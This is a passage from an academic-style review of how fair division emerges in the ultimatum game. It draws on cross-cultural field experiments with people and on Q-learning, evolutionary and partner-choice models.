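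People offered more to anonymous partners where they bought more of their food. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, which summarises both projects, adds that the association is independent of income, wealth, education, community size, sex and age. Followers of world religions also offered more, though not on every measure. The proposed explanation is cultural. Trade with strangers works only if people can expect fair treatment from someone they may never see again, so societies that trade a lot develop norms of fairness, and their members come to follow these norms even when nobody can punish unfairness.

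People in larger communities were more willing to give up money to punish low offers. Someone who cheats in a village soon gets a bad reputation, but many people in a larger community will not hear about it, so fairness there may depend more on people who are willing to pay to enforce it.

A later experiment in China is consistent with this division of labour between reputation and punishment. In *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked 501 people in 17 communities, from small villages to large cities, to donate money, and found that people in small, stable communities gave more. Larger communities may therefore enforce fairness more without being more generous, although donating money differs somewhat from dividing it between two players.

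### Does the market cause the fairness?

Henrich and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they could not tell which way causality ran. Fair-minded people might move to places with markets, or markets might spread more easily where people already treat strangers fairly. Evidence from 57 communities in Ethiopia counts against migration as the explanation, because the association between markets and fairness appears there even though customary rules tie people to their land. Fairness could still have come first. *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups* (Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann, 2025) proposes something similar for early humans, that expectations of fairness made group life less stressful and so helped groups to grow.

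The association between market involvement and fairness mostly disappears within societies. Henrich and colleagues found no relation between wage labour and ultimatum offers in six groups, and wage earners clearly offered more only among the Orma. Tsimane villagers near the market town played no differently from those in remote villages, yet a person's village was the best predictor of their offers. If buying and selling taught fairness directly, the people who traded most should have been the fairest. A norm could produce the pattern in the data, since everyone in a community learns the same rule whether or not they trade much, but so could any other trait that the whole community shares.

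Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace argued from games in villages of a single Indian population that such local differences had been underrated. They found that 4 percent of the variation in contributions to a common pot lay between villages, and thought this roughly comparable to the 12 percent that Henrich's team had reported between societies. Differences in demography and ecology, they suggested, might explain what the team had attributed to culture. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that 12 is three times 4, and that more than half of their sites had included several communities. They then divided up the variation in the newer data:

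| Behaviour | Variation between sites | Variation between communities within a site |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in the dictator game | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Offers in the third-party game | 10% | 4.3% |
| Lowest offer a responder accepts | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer a bystander leaves unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

The reply is right on the narrow point, because most of the variation between groups lies between sites. The table also shows a limit on how much markets can explain. A trait common to everyone at a site can explain no more of the variation than the share in the middle column, so at least three quarters of the variation in ultimatum offers must have other causes. Where people live is a better predictor of their willingness to punish than of their offers, and punishment is more direct evidence of a norm.

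Henrich and colleagues also reply that norms are specific to contexts and affect play only if the game brings them to mind. This is plausible but harder to test, because whenever culture makes no difference in a game, one can say that the game failed to cue the norm. Comparing neighbouring peoples is more useful here. *Fair Topologies* describes research on the Pimbwe and the Sukuma of Tanzania, who live in similar environments under similar political systems but have very different social institutions. The Sukuma played the ultimatum game significantly more fairly, a difference that is hard to attribute to ecology.

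### Unfamiliar games and local customs

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, object that the games themselves are strange, because nobody in ordinary life receives free money and has to share it with someone they know nothing about. Players must therefore guess whose money it is. The Lamalera, who hunt together, may see it as joint property, while the Machiguenga, who farm alone, may see it as their own. People with the same sense of fairness could then make very different offers.

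Henrich's team could rule out differences in procedure as the explanation, because the same experimenter, using the same protocol, got average offers of 26 percent from the Machiguenga, 34 percent from the Mapuche in Chile and 48 percent from students in Los Angeles. But the team's observations suggest that people understood the same instructions differently. The Orma, for example, named one of the games after the *harambee*, a village collection for a road or a school. In Papua New Guinea, Au and Gnau proposers often offered more than half, and responders often refused. Accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt and lowers their status, so rejecting an offer is not always a way of enforcing fairness.

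This objection is less serious for the study of norms than it first appears. On Bicchieri's definition, people have to know that a rule applies to a type of situation before they can follow it. A whaler who divides the money as he would divide a whale is still following a rule of division. It remains unclear whether markets make people fairer or only change which rule they think applies when dividing money with a stranger. Baumard and Sperber propose a sensible test: tell the Lamalera and the Machiguenga where the money came from and how the players are related, then see whether the two groups still divide it differently.

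Anonymity raises a similar problem. Villagers rarely deal with strangers, and *Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005) questions whether players in such small groups can be anonymous. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) had 316 pairs of villagers in Sierra Leone play the ultimatum game, and average offers rose when proposers learned who the receiver was. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier anonymous games in small-scale societies matched real cooperation poorly. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) defend the games, arguing that anonymity shows what people do without reputation or obligations and may reveal local norms for dealing with strangers.

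If they are right, low offers from the Machiguenga do not show that they lack fairness norms, because their norms may cover only people they know. Market integration would then correlate with how widely a norm applies, and applying to unfamiliar partners is part of what distinguishes a norm from a private arrangement.

### Children in seven societies

In the animal experiments, refusing usually left the partner's reward untouched. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015), a child who refused took away the partner's treats as well. Two children sat facing each other across an apparatus with two trays, on which an experimenter placed small treats. One child made all the decisions. Pulling a green handle tipped the trays outwards, so both children got their treats. Pulling a red handle tipped the trays inwards and dropped all the treats into a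 middle bowl, so neither child got any.

The study covered 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The deciding children were 4 to 15 years old and played with a peer of the same gender and similar age. Each decider faced eight equal divisions, which gave both children one treat, and eight unequal ones. For some deciders, the unequal divisions always gave them one treat and their partner four, and for others the reverse. Blake and colleagues counted a child as averse to inequality if the child rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

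Disadvantageous inequity aversion appeared in all seven societies. It appeared earliest in the United States and Canada, by the age of 4 to 6, and latest in Mexico, by 10. Advantageous inequity aversion appeared only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, where it developed several years later than the disadvantageous kind.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting an advantageous split takes a much stronger aversion to inequality than rejecting a disadvantageous one. A child that accepts one treat against four has a utility of 1 − 3α, so it does better to reject if alpha is above 1/3. A child that accepts four treats against one has a utility of 4 − 3β, so it should reject only if beta is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta stays below 1, so under their model no child would reject the larger share. The children who did reject it may have been following a rule or protecting their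 reputation in front of a peer and an adult, and Blake and colleagues consider both explanations.

The more widespread aversion may not have much to do with fairness either. A child who gives up one treat so that a partner loses four may just not want a rival to get ahead. Blake and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and suggest that Maya children in the Mexican village may have developed the aversion at a later age because they compete less with each other.

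Blake and colleagues suggest that market integration might explain where aversion to advantageous inequity appeared, since children in market societies see more equal division between strangers. Their own sites do not fit this neatly, because children from Ugandan farming villages of about 500 people showed the aversion, while Senegalese children in Dakar, a city of three million with a trade and service economy, did not. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on Western norms, but Blake and colleagues did not test this. Children elsewhere may acquire the aversion later, as adolescents or adults.

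### Learning fairness from another person

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people pick up such an aversion from someone else, in an experiment with 200 adults in the United States. Participants first responded to ultimatum offers of about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, each apparently from a different proposer. They then accepted or rejected offers on behalf of another receiver, the Teacher, with no effect on their own earnings. After each choice, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

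For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected offers that gave the Teacher too little and accepted generous ones. For the other half, the Teacher also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much. Both groups afterwards rejected poor offers more often. The second group also became more willing to reject offers that favoured themselves. Their rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the first group's for offers of 70 percent, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 percent. They also came to rate these offers as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

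In a second experiment, participants got no feedback on the extreme offers. Those whose Teacher had rejected offers of 70 percent still became more likely to reject 90 percent for themselves, and the increase was 12 points larger than in the comparison group. They had apparently learned an attitude to inequality instead of a separate answer for each offer. A model in which the learner infers the Teacher's alpha and beta also fitted their choices better than simple reinforcement learning. The transfer is unsurprising under the formula, because rejecting 70 percent takes a beta above 1.75, while rejecting 90 percent takes only one above 1.125. Anyone who infers that the Teacher would refuse the smaller advantage should therefore expect the Teacher to refuse the larger one too.

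The effect is moderate, and its size is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues had no group with an indifferent Teacher. Some of the difference could come from participants in the comparison group learning to accept generous offers. Participants may also have taken the Teacher's ratings as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Still, they gave up their own money in response to new proposers, so they did more than repeat the Teacher's answers.

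### Other people as a source of fairness for learning agents

Most of these findings concern people who grew up among others with established rules. Two untrained reinforcement learners that play only each other have no such rules to learn, so their failure to divide equally would not show that learning agents in general would fail. An experimenter could place an untrained agent in a population that already divides equally and punishes greed, and compare it with an agent that trains among other untrained agents. The punishers would need an incentive to keep punishing, since punishment lowers their own reward.

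An agent can also learn from another's judgements instead of its own payoffs, as Zhang's participants did. Whether it then handles new cases depends on how it stores what it learns. A Q-learning agent that keeps a separate value for each offer would learn nothing about an offer of 90 from feedback on an offer of 70, but an agent that estimates how much its teacher minds inequality could use that feedback to judge both offers.

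## Does repeated interaction lead learning agents to divide equally?

In a single ultimatum game, a responder that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to refuse a low offer. In a repeated game it does, because a refusal now may bring better offers later. Game theorists knew by the 1950s that players who give enough weight to the future can sustain almost any division that leaves each of them better off than the worst the other could impose, a result called the folk theorem. In the ultimatum game, the worst is zero for both players, since the responder can refuse everything and the proposer can offer nothing. Players who give enough weight to the future can therefore sustain almost any split of 100 points.

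Suppose a pair has settled on giving the responder *s* points in every round. The responder refuses anything less, and if it ever accepts less, the proposer offers nothing from then on. When the proposer tries a lower offer, the responder can take it and get nothing afterwards, or refuse and get *s* in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, those later rounds are worth γ*s*/(1 − γ) today. At γ = 0.5 this equals *s*, which is more than the lower offer, so the responder refuses. The proposer gains nothing from the lower offer and does best to keep offering *s*.

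The condition does not depend on *s*, so a discount factor of 0.5 or more makes the 90–10 and 10–90 splits stable as well as the equal split. Repetition therefore permits equal division, but how a pair of agents learns determines which stable division they reach.

### How a Q-learner takes the future into account

Most of the experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps its value estimates in a table, and after every round it updates the entry for the action that it has just taken:

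new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

Here λ is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The part in the second pair of brackets is the agent's latest estimate of the action's value. Suppose an action has a value of 4, earns a reward of 0.5, and leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 5. With γ at 0.9, the latest estimate is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the value from 4 to 4.1, while a learning rate of 0.9 moves it to 4.9, which replaces most of what the agent had learned.

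An agent that received 0.5 in every round forever would eventually value the action that earns it at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Future rewards enter the table only through the best value in the next situation, so what the agent learns depends heavily on which situations it can distinguish.

Usually the agent takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability, called the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. Without exploration, a responder that always accepts low offers might never learn what happens when it refuses one.

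### Two learners and three possible offers

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies two Q-learners playing the ultimatum game over a sum of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder simultaneously picks one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. The deal succeeds if the offer is at least that high.

Both agents remember the previous round's offer and threshold, which gives nine possible situations. They take turns as proposer and keep a separate table for each role. They start with random values, explore 1 percent of the time, and play 100 million rounds before the researchers measure their behavior.

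With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents mostly offer half and demand half, although nothing in the reward favours equality. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports this outcome in about 85 percent of cases. In nearly all the others, the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder accepts.

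The agents get there in two phases. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds, they drop whatever leads to failed deals. Responders that demand 0.8 rarely get it, so this threshold disappears first. Offering 0.8 then has no advantage over offering less, and proposers abandon it too. The combination of a 0.3 offer and a 0.5 threshold also dies out, because it never produces a deal. Three combinations remain:

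| Offer | Threshold | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | The proposer discovers that 0.3 is enough and lowers its offer |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The responder tries a threshold of 0.5, and the proposer either raises its offer or does not |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The pair usually stays here |

The first row shows a weakness of the equal split. While the proposer is offering 0.5, a responder with a threshold of 0.3 earns just as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. The responder's immediate reward doesn't reflect the risk of a low threshold, so it keeps that threshold and the proposer takes advantage by offering less. In the second row, the outcome depends on how the proposer responds to the higher threshold. If it offers half, both agents start earning again and the equal split takes hold. If it keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing and eventually returns to accepting that offer.

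This process fails when agents are short-sighted or forgetful. When the learning rate and discount factor are both 0.1, only the accepted low offer is stable, because a responder that ignores future rewards has no reason to refuse it. When both are 0.9, the agents value future rewards but overwrite their experience so fast that neither can rely on the other's behaviour. The equal split then competes with the other two combinations in the table. When the agents are both forgetful and short-sighted, the responder accepts anything and the proposer makes nearly random offers.

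### How long each side can afford to hold out

When the roles alternate, two agents that always offer each other 0.3 get 0.7 and 0.3 in turn, so their totals are equal even though each split is unequal. Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern when each agent kept one role throughout. Fixed roles are the better test, because a low offer then leaves the responder permanently worse off.

With fixed roles and a discount factor of 0.9, accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to the responder. Getting 0.5 in every round is worth 5, but if the responder must first refuse for *k* rounds, this falls to 5 × 0.9^*k*, which is 4.5 after one round, 3.28 after four and 2.95 after five. The responder therefore does better by holding out if the proposer gives in within four rounds. At a discount factor of 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33 and a single refusal reduces the value of the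 equal split to 0.06, which is why short-sighted responders accept.

But the proposer can hold out too. Giving in is worth 5 to it, while keeping 0.7 in every round is worth 7, or 7 × 0.9^*k* if the responder refuses for *k* rounds first. Holding out is therefore better for the proposer if the responder gives in after at most three refusals. Each side does best to hold out if it expects the other to give in soon, and neither can know in advance which will give in first.

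The same calculation for other low offers helps explain another result. Zheng and colleagues varied the lowest offer on the menu and found that equal splits became less common as it approached half:

| Low offer | Refusals the responder can afford | Refusals the proposer can afford | Runs' share of equal splits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 80% |
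| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The responder can hold out longer than the proposer when the low offer is far below half, because it has proportionally more to gain. Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the responder's income by five, while moving from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the proposer's. At 0.45, the loss from refusing for one round just cancels the responder's gain from getting half afterwards, and either outcome is about equally likely.

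In general, replacing a low offer *l* with half multiplies the responder's share by 0.5/*l*, and the reverse change multiplies the proposer's share by (1 − *l*)/0.5. The first factor is always larger, because *l*(1 − *l*) is below 0.25 for any *l* other than a half. If the responder demands more than half, the same algebra gives the proposer the advantage. So patience gives the equal split an edge over any single alternative, which the folk theorem alone does not. The edge is small when the alternative is close to half.

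Q-learners instead act on values learned from experience, which can make a proposer much slower to change its offer than this calculation would justify. Zheng and colleagues find that, at a discount factor of 0.9, a proposer that has learned to keep 0.7 would change its offer after a single refusal only if its learning rate exceeded 0.8.

Their formula can be extended to a learning rate of 0.1. The proposer values its low offer at 7 and an offer of half at 5. Each refusal moves the value of the low offer a tenth of the way towards 4.5, which is what the proposer expects if it earns nothing now and offers half from the next round. Bringing the value below 5 takes 16 refusals, far more than the four that the responder can sustain. The outcome is therefore decided early, while the values are still small and unsettled, and some pairs get stuck on the low offer.

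Zheng and colleagues describe the second phase as a branching process, in which a pair that reaches one of the two stable outcomes stays there apart from brief disturbances by exploration. The 85 percent is therefore mostly the share of runs in which the pair ends up dividing equally, not how often each agent offers half. In the other runs, an identical pair ends up dividing 70–30 indefinitely by chance.

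### What the proposer needs to know

Zhang, Ou and colleagues also changed what the proposer remembers. In one version it recalls only its own last offer and not the responder's threshold. When both agents then learn from their payoffs alone, equal division disappears completely, and the proposer offers 0.3 while the responder accepts. (They could bring it back by giving the responder a built-in fairness reward, but that is a different route to fairness.)

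In this version, the agents still meet the same partner in every round and weight future rewards just as heavily, but the proposer's table no longer has a separate row for "the responder has just raised its threshold". The proposer cannot learn to raise its offer in that situation, so a responder probably gains nothing by holding out for a few rounds. Repetition and patience are not enough for equal division if the proposer cannot base its next offer on what its partner did last time.

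In *Decoding fairness*, the experimenters gave each agent a permanent partner and a record of that partner's last threshold, and removing the record was enough to remove the fair outcome. The paper's conclusion that the agents' drive to maximise reward is sufficient to explain fairness, without any external factors, is therefore too strong.

Information was also the critical condition in an earlier model. In *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed that fairness evolves if proposers can find out something about which deals a responder has accepted in the past. They linked this to reputation. If a proposer can learn about a responder from others, the two need not have met before, and refusing an offer can benefit the responder with many future partners instead of just one.

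Without such an advantage from refusing, learning agents tend to behave as theory predicts for selfish players. For example, *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) trained a proposer and a responder together, rewarding each with the money it received. The proposer learned to make unfair offers, and the responder learned to accept any split.

The researchers then replaced the responder with one that had learned from examples written by a language model to reject offers below 20 percent. The proposer ended up keeping 8 dollars and offering 2. With a responder trained to reject any unbalanced split, the pair settled near 50–50. The proposer was equally selfish in all three cases and learned to offer the least that its partner would accept.

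### Would the result survive a longer menu?

In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a proposer can make only a low offer of 0.3, a fair offer of 0.5 or an overgenerous offer of 0.8. If 0.3 is refused, the proposer cannot try 0.4 or 0.45. It has to offer half or keep only a fifth. The agents might therefore have settled on a different split if more offers had been available. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete options are a simplification and suggest using neural networks to study continuous ones.

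In their own results with a low offer of 0.45, only about half of the outcomes were equal, which suggests that equal division may be less likely when offers close to half are available. A longer menu would have many such offers, and a proposer could move down through them in small steps. Suppose offers can change by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. A responder that has been getting 0.50 and now faces 0.49 can accept, which is worth 4.9, or refuse for one round to get 0.50 back, which is worth 4.5, so it does better to accept. The same is true at every later step until its share falls to about 0.10, when getting back 0.01 in each future round is enough to make up for losing one round's share.

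A responder that foresaw the whole decline in offers would refuse at the start. It could also try to raise its threshold gradually, since the proposer would rather concede a hundredth than lose a round. But learners lower their thresholds more easily than they raise them. A responder that lowers its threshold by accident loses nothing at first, so the mistake can persist until the proposer finds it, whereas raising the threshold loses the deal immediately.

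De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, observed a slide of this kind. Their agents could offer any amount from 0 to 10, and each agent used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. Each agent repeatedly tried a slightly different number and moved towards whichever earned more. In each game, two neighbours in a network played in randomly assigned roles.

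Half of the learners started with numbers around 4.5 and the other half near zero. After 3,000 games per agent, populations of only learners had converged on 0.01, whether they had 50 members or 500. In tests with three agents, offers moved towards the lowest acceptance threshold in the group.

The learners settled on equal or nearly equal division only when the researchers added agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less. In a population of 50, the average number reached only 2.87 when 30 percent were these fixed agents, and 4.12 when 50 percent were. Far fewer were needed when agents could also replace their partners. As with the fair responder above, the learners adopted a standard that other agents already enforced.

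The continuous offers alone do not explain the slide. The agents of de Jong and colleagues had no memory of past rounds and gave no weight to future ones, so they could not learn that refusing an offer would benefit them later. They also changed partners from game to game. De Jong and colleagues call the downward pull an artefact of the learning method, in which two agents trying to match each other tend to drag each other down. The experiment shows that fine-grained offers do not lead to equality by themselves. It does not show what patient agents with a memory would do with the same choice of offers.

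A model by Wu and colleagues, described in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to answering that. Its agents are arranged on a two-dimensional grid and use Q-learning to decide whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds, so the equal split is not a ready-made option. They ended up fairer than agents that imitate successful neighbours, and were again fairest when they valued both past experience and future rewards. This suggests that the effect of patience is not due only to the three-option menu. But agents can be fairer than imitators without dividing equally, and the review gives no figure for how close the offers came to half.

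The most detailed evidence on patient learners with many options comes from simulated markets. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) had two Q-learning firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. Producing more lowers the price for both firms, so they can cooperate by both holding back, which earns them more at their customers' expense. How much each produces determines how they share the gain.

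The researchers made one firm's costs progressively lower than the other's and compared the resulting profits with several theories of bargaining, one of which predicted equal profits. The results best matched a rule called equal relative gains, under which both firms' profits rise by the same proportion above what they would earn without an agreement. In one case, the lower-cost firm would earn 1,089 under ordinary competition and the other 225. If cooperation raises both profits by a tenth, the firms earn about 1,198 and 248. The lower-cost firm therefore still earns more and also gets most of the additional profit.

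When the two firms have the same costs, this rule and the equal split predict the same profits, so an experiment with identical agents could not distinguish them. The ultimatum game has a similar limitation because both agents get zero when a deal fails, so an equal division may reflect their equally bad alternatives more than any tendency towards equality. Giving one agent a small payment whenever an offer is refused would show which explanation is right.

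### Many bargains, no common rule

Zheng and colleagues extended their experiment to 50 agents arranged in a line, each playing with its two nearest neighbours. Equal splits again made up more than 80 percent of outcomes. Each agent keeps separate tables for its two neighbours, so nothing it learns from one affects how it treats the other. The result therefore shows that pairs bargaining independently usually split equally, not that the population acquired a norm.

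Some agents should therefore treat their neighbours differently. If 80 percent of pairs settle on the equal split and the rest on the low offer, independently of one another, then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of agents with two neighbours would divide equally with one and unequally with the other. An agent that followed one rule for everyone would not do this. The agents also have no table for deciding how to treat somebody new.

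A better test would use one table for all partners, or move agents to new partners after training. Two agents from pairs that divided equally would probably keep dividing equally, since their habits match. Pairing a responder that demands half with a proposer used to offering 0.3 would be more informative. If the population has a fairness norm, every responder should refuse the proposer's low offers, and the proposer should eventually adapt. If each pair had only settled on its own split, the outcome would depend on which of the two agents gave in first.

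The same limitation weakens the comparison with people. Zheng and colleagues note that their agents, like human players, mostly reject very low offers and accept those near half. But the agents refuse because they will meet the same partner again. The villagers in the cross-cultural experiments described above played with anonymous partners and had no later rounds to recover what they lost by refusing. A model of long-term bargaining can reproduce the villagers' choices without explaining them, unless people carry habits from lasting relationships into games with strangers.

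### Why longer games can be less fair

Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, found that fairness is more common in their model when interactions are short, which seems to contradict the Q-learning results.

Their agents do not learn individually. Each has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more spread through the population by a simulated process of birth and death. Proposers and responders form two separate populations. The proposer offers either half or 0.05, and at the same time the responder demands one of these amounts. The discount factor here is the probability that a pair will play another round, so a pair plays 10 rounds on average at 0.9 but only 1.4 at 0.3. Strategies are reactive, which means that they depend only on the partner's last move:

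| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Half | Always half |
| Unfair | Low | Always low |
| Complier | Half | Copies the partner's last move |
| Anti-complier | Half | Does the opposite of the partner's last move |

If everyone is a complier, all pairs start with half and stay there, and each proposer earns 0.5 per round. Suppose one proposer instead always offers 0.05. In the first round, the responder demands half and the deal fails. From the second round on, the responder lowers its demand to match the offer, and the proposer keeps 0.95. Its average payoff over the whole interaction is 0.95 times the discount factor, which exceeds 0.5 once the discount factor is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. This corresponds to just over two rounds, so in longer interactions the unfair proposer more than makes up for the deal it lost at the start.

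A population of complier proposers and fair responders resists unfair pairs however many rounds they play, because a responder that never lowers its demand leaves an unfair proposer with nothing in every round. But as long as proposers offer half, a complier responder earns as much as a fair one, so compliers can gradually replace the fair responders by chance, and unfair proposers can then invade. Q-learners have the same problem when a responder's threshold drops to 0.3 while offers are still at half, because the drop doesn't change the responder's payoff.

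Mandal and colleagues also ran long-run simulations that started with entirely unfair populations and introduced new strategies at random. They recorded how often both sides chose half after 100,000 generations. With 50 agents in each population and strong selection for higher payoffs, fairness was more common at a discount factor of 0.3 than at 0.9. At 0.3, most populations consisted of complier proposers with either complier or fair responders. At 0.9, pairs of compliers were almost absent, and some populations consisted of unfair proposers with compliant responders. In large populations, fairness fell abruptly as the discount factor rose near the critical value of 0.53.

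Fairness also declined as populations grew. In this model, an unfair population is stable against every fair combination of strategies, whatever the discount factor. Fairness therefore needs chance to get started, and chance has less effect in large populations. When selection was weak, chance largely determined the outcome, and neither population size nor the length of the interaction made much difference.

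These results depend heavily on the compliers' first move. At a discount factor of 0.3, 70 percent of pairs never play a second round, so fairness depends almost entirely on that move. Mandal and colleagues assume that compliers begin by offering or demanding half, and they include none that begin low. The finding that short interactions favour fairness therefore partly reflects this assumption, and it is not good evidence that brief encounters produce fairness on their own.

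The model also leaves out mistakes, which would lower compliers' payoffs. If a proposer once offered 0.05 by accident, it would copy its partner's high demand in the next round while its partner copied the low offer. They would then keep swapping moves, and every second deal would fail until another mistake broke the cycle. Mandal and colleagues list mistakes as an extension still to be studied, along with letting the responder see the offer before deciding, as in the usual ultimatum game.

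The conflict with *Decoding fairness* is smaller than it first appears. More rounds help a responder that holds out for better offers, because it can enjoy them for longer, but hurt one that refuses once and then complies, because the proposer can exploit it for longer. Q-learners can learn to hold out, though not in every run, while the compliers in Mandal and colleagues' study are designed to give in after one refusal. We therefore cannot predict the division from the number of rounds without also knowing how responders react to a low offer.

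People who play repeatedly do seem to hold out for more. Mandal and colleagues cite an experiment in which responders facing the same partner many times rejected even many fair offers, to gain a reputation for toughness and a larger share. A responder that can force a proposer to offer half may try to get more. Neither model can show whether learning agents would do the same in small steps, because one allows no offer above half and the other allows none between half and 0.8.

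## Does the freedom to choose partners lead to equal shares?

A responder that always meets the same proposer can only refuse low offers and wait for better ones. If it can change partners, it can also leave and bargain with another proposer. Its outside option is what it expects to get by leaving, and it has no reason to accept less. Brosnan and de Waal's explanation of inequity aversion relies on partner choice, since noticing a bad deal helps an animal only if it can find a better one.

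Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard argued in 2011, in *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness*, that outside options can lead to equal division. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, restate and extend the argument. In this argument, two strangers meet to divide a sum of 1, and the roles of proposer and responder are assigned at random. If the responder refuses the offer, both look for new partners, and roles are assigned at random again at the next meeting.

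If everyone in the population offers *x*, the responder will get *x* at its next meeting if it responds again and 1 − *x* if it proposes. Both roles are equally likely, so it can expect half the sum on average. With a discount factor of γ, that is worth γ/2 now, so the responder should refuse any offer below 0.45 if γ is 0.9, and any offer below 0.25 if γ is 0.5.

The customary offer *x* drops out of this calculation. If everyone offers nothing, a responder that refuses still has a one-in-two chance of proposing next time and keeping everything. A proposer therefore has to offer at least γ/2 and has no reason to offer more, whereas long-term partners can sustain almost any split. The discount factor here reflects how much agents lose by changing partners, and the smaller that loss, the closer the offer comes to half.

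The argument assumes that refusing only postpones a deal. If every agent plays a fixed number of rounds and gets a new partner in each, a responder that refuses loses that round's payoff and gets no extra meeting to replace it, so its outside option is zero. An experiment that only reshuffles its agents after every round therefore doesn't give them partner choice in this sense.

### Fixed roles and unequal numbers

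The result changes if some agents always propose and others always respond. Suppose that a responder hears an offer only after meeting a proposer, and that all proposers offer half. With γ at 0.9, leaving to get 0.5 elsewhere is worth 0.45, so a proposer can offer 0.45 and the responder will accept. Once every proposer does this, leaving is worth only 0.405, and offers can fall again. They shrink by a tenth at each step until almost nothing is left. Responders are free to leave, but this doesn't help them because they expect the same offer from every other proposer.

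If responders can see all the offers before choosing a partner, proposers have to compete. With three proposers and two responders, one proposer is left without a partner and earns nothing, so it does better to outbid the others. Offers then rise well above half, towards the whole sum. Roth and colleagues found something similar in a market game where nine proposers bid for a single responder. If there are more responders than proposers, the responders compete instead, and their share falls towards zero.

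When the two sides are equal in number, nobody is left without a partner, so neither side has to accept a smaller share. Any split, including an equal one, is then stable if all pairs use it.

Experiments with people show a similar pattern. *Data from: Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) reports that people who compete to be chosen as partners become either over-generous or over-selfish when they divide money, and proposes that the division depends on outside options.

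Partner choice alone is therefore not enough to produce equal shares. It moves each division towards what the two sides could get elsewhere. When agents regularly swap roles, that is half each. When roles are fixed, balanced numbers of agents in the two roles remove the pressure towards an unequal split but do not make the split equal.

### Strong and weak partners

In many species, the same individuals dominate most of their encounters, so roles are not random. Debove, Baumard and André tested whether equal division would still evolve under this condition. They simulated a population in which a strong individual always proposes when it meets a weak one, while two equally strong individuals are assigned roles at random. Individuals inherited their offers and minimum demands, with separate values for strong and weak partners, and those that earned more left more offspring.

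The strong initially offered the weak nothing. Their offers rose over the generations to nearly half when partnerships lasted about a hundred times as long as the search for a new partner, but stayed very low when that ratio was reversed.

A weak individual can refuse a strong one because it may meet another weak one next, and with that partner it gets half on average. If *w* is the fraction of weak individuals, the lowest offer *p* that a weak individual should accept from a strong one satisfies

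*p* = γ × [*w*/2 + (1 − *w*) × *p*]

The bracket contains what the weak individual expects at its next meeting, which is half from a weak partner and *p* from a strong one. Solving for *p* gives these offers:

| Discount factor | All weak | Half weak | One in twenty weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Debove and colleagues conclude that an individual's best opportunity matters more than its average one, because strong individuals in their simulations shared almost equally even when only 5 percent of the population was weak. The table shows how much this depends on individuals losing little while they search for a partner. At a discount factor of 0.9, a weak individual that rarely meets another weak one has to accept about a sixth of the sum.

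The model also limits the advantage of strength, because a strong individual gets to propose but can't stop weak ones from meeting each other. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to interact with them. They argue that guarding a partner takes time away from productive work. That may be true of hunters, but a program that controls which other programs an agent can contact may be able to restrict that agent's choices without losing much productive time.

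### Shares in proportion to contributions

In the model from *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017), a low producer contributes 1 unit to a partnership and a high producer contributes 2. One partner, picked at random, decides how to divide the total, and the other knows the proposed split before agreeing to cooperate.

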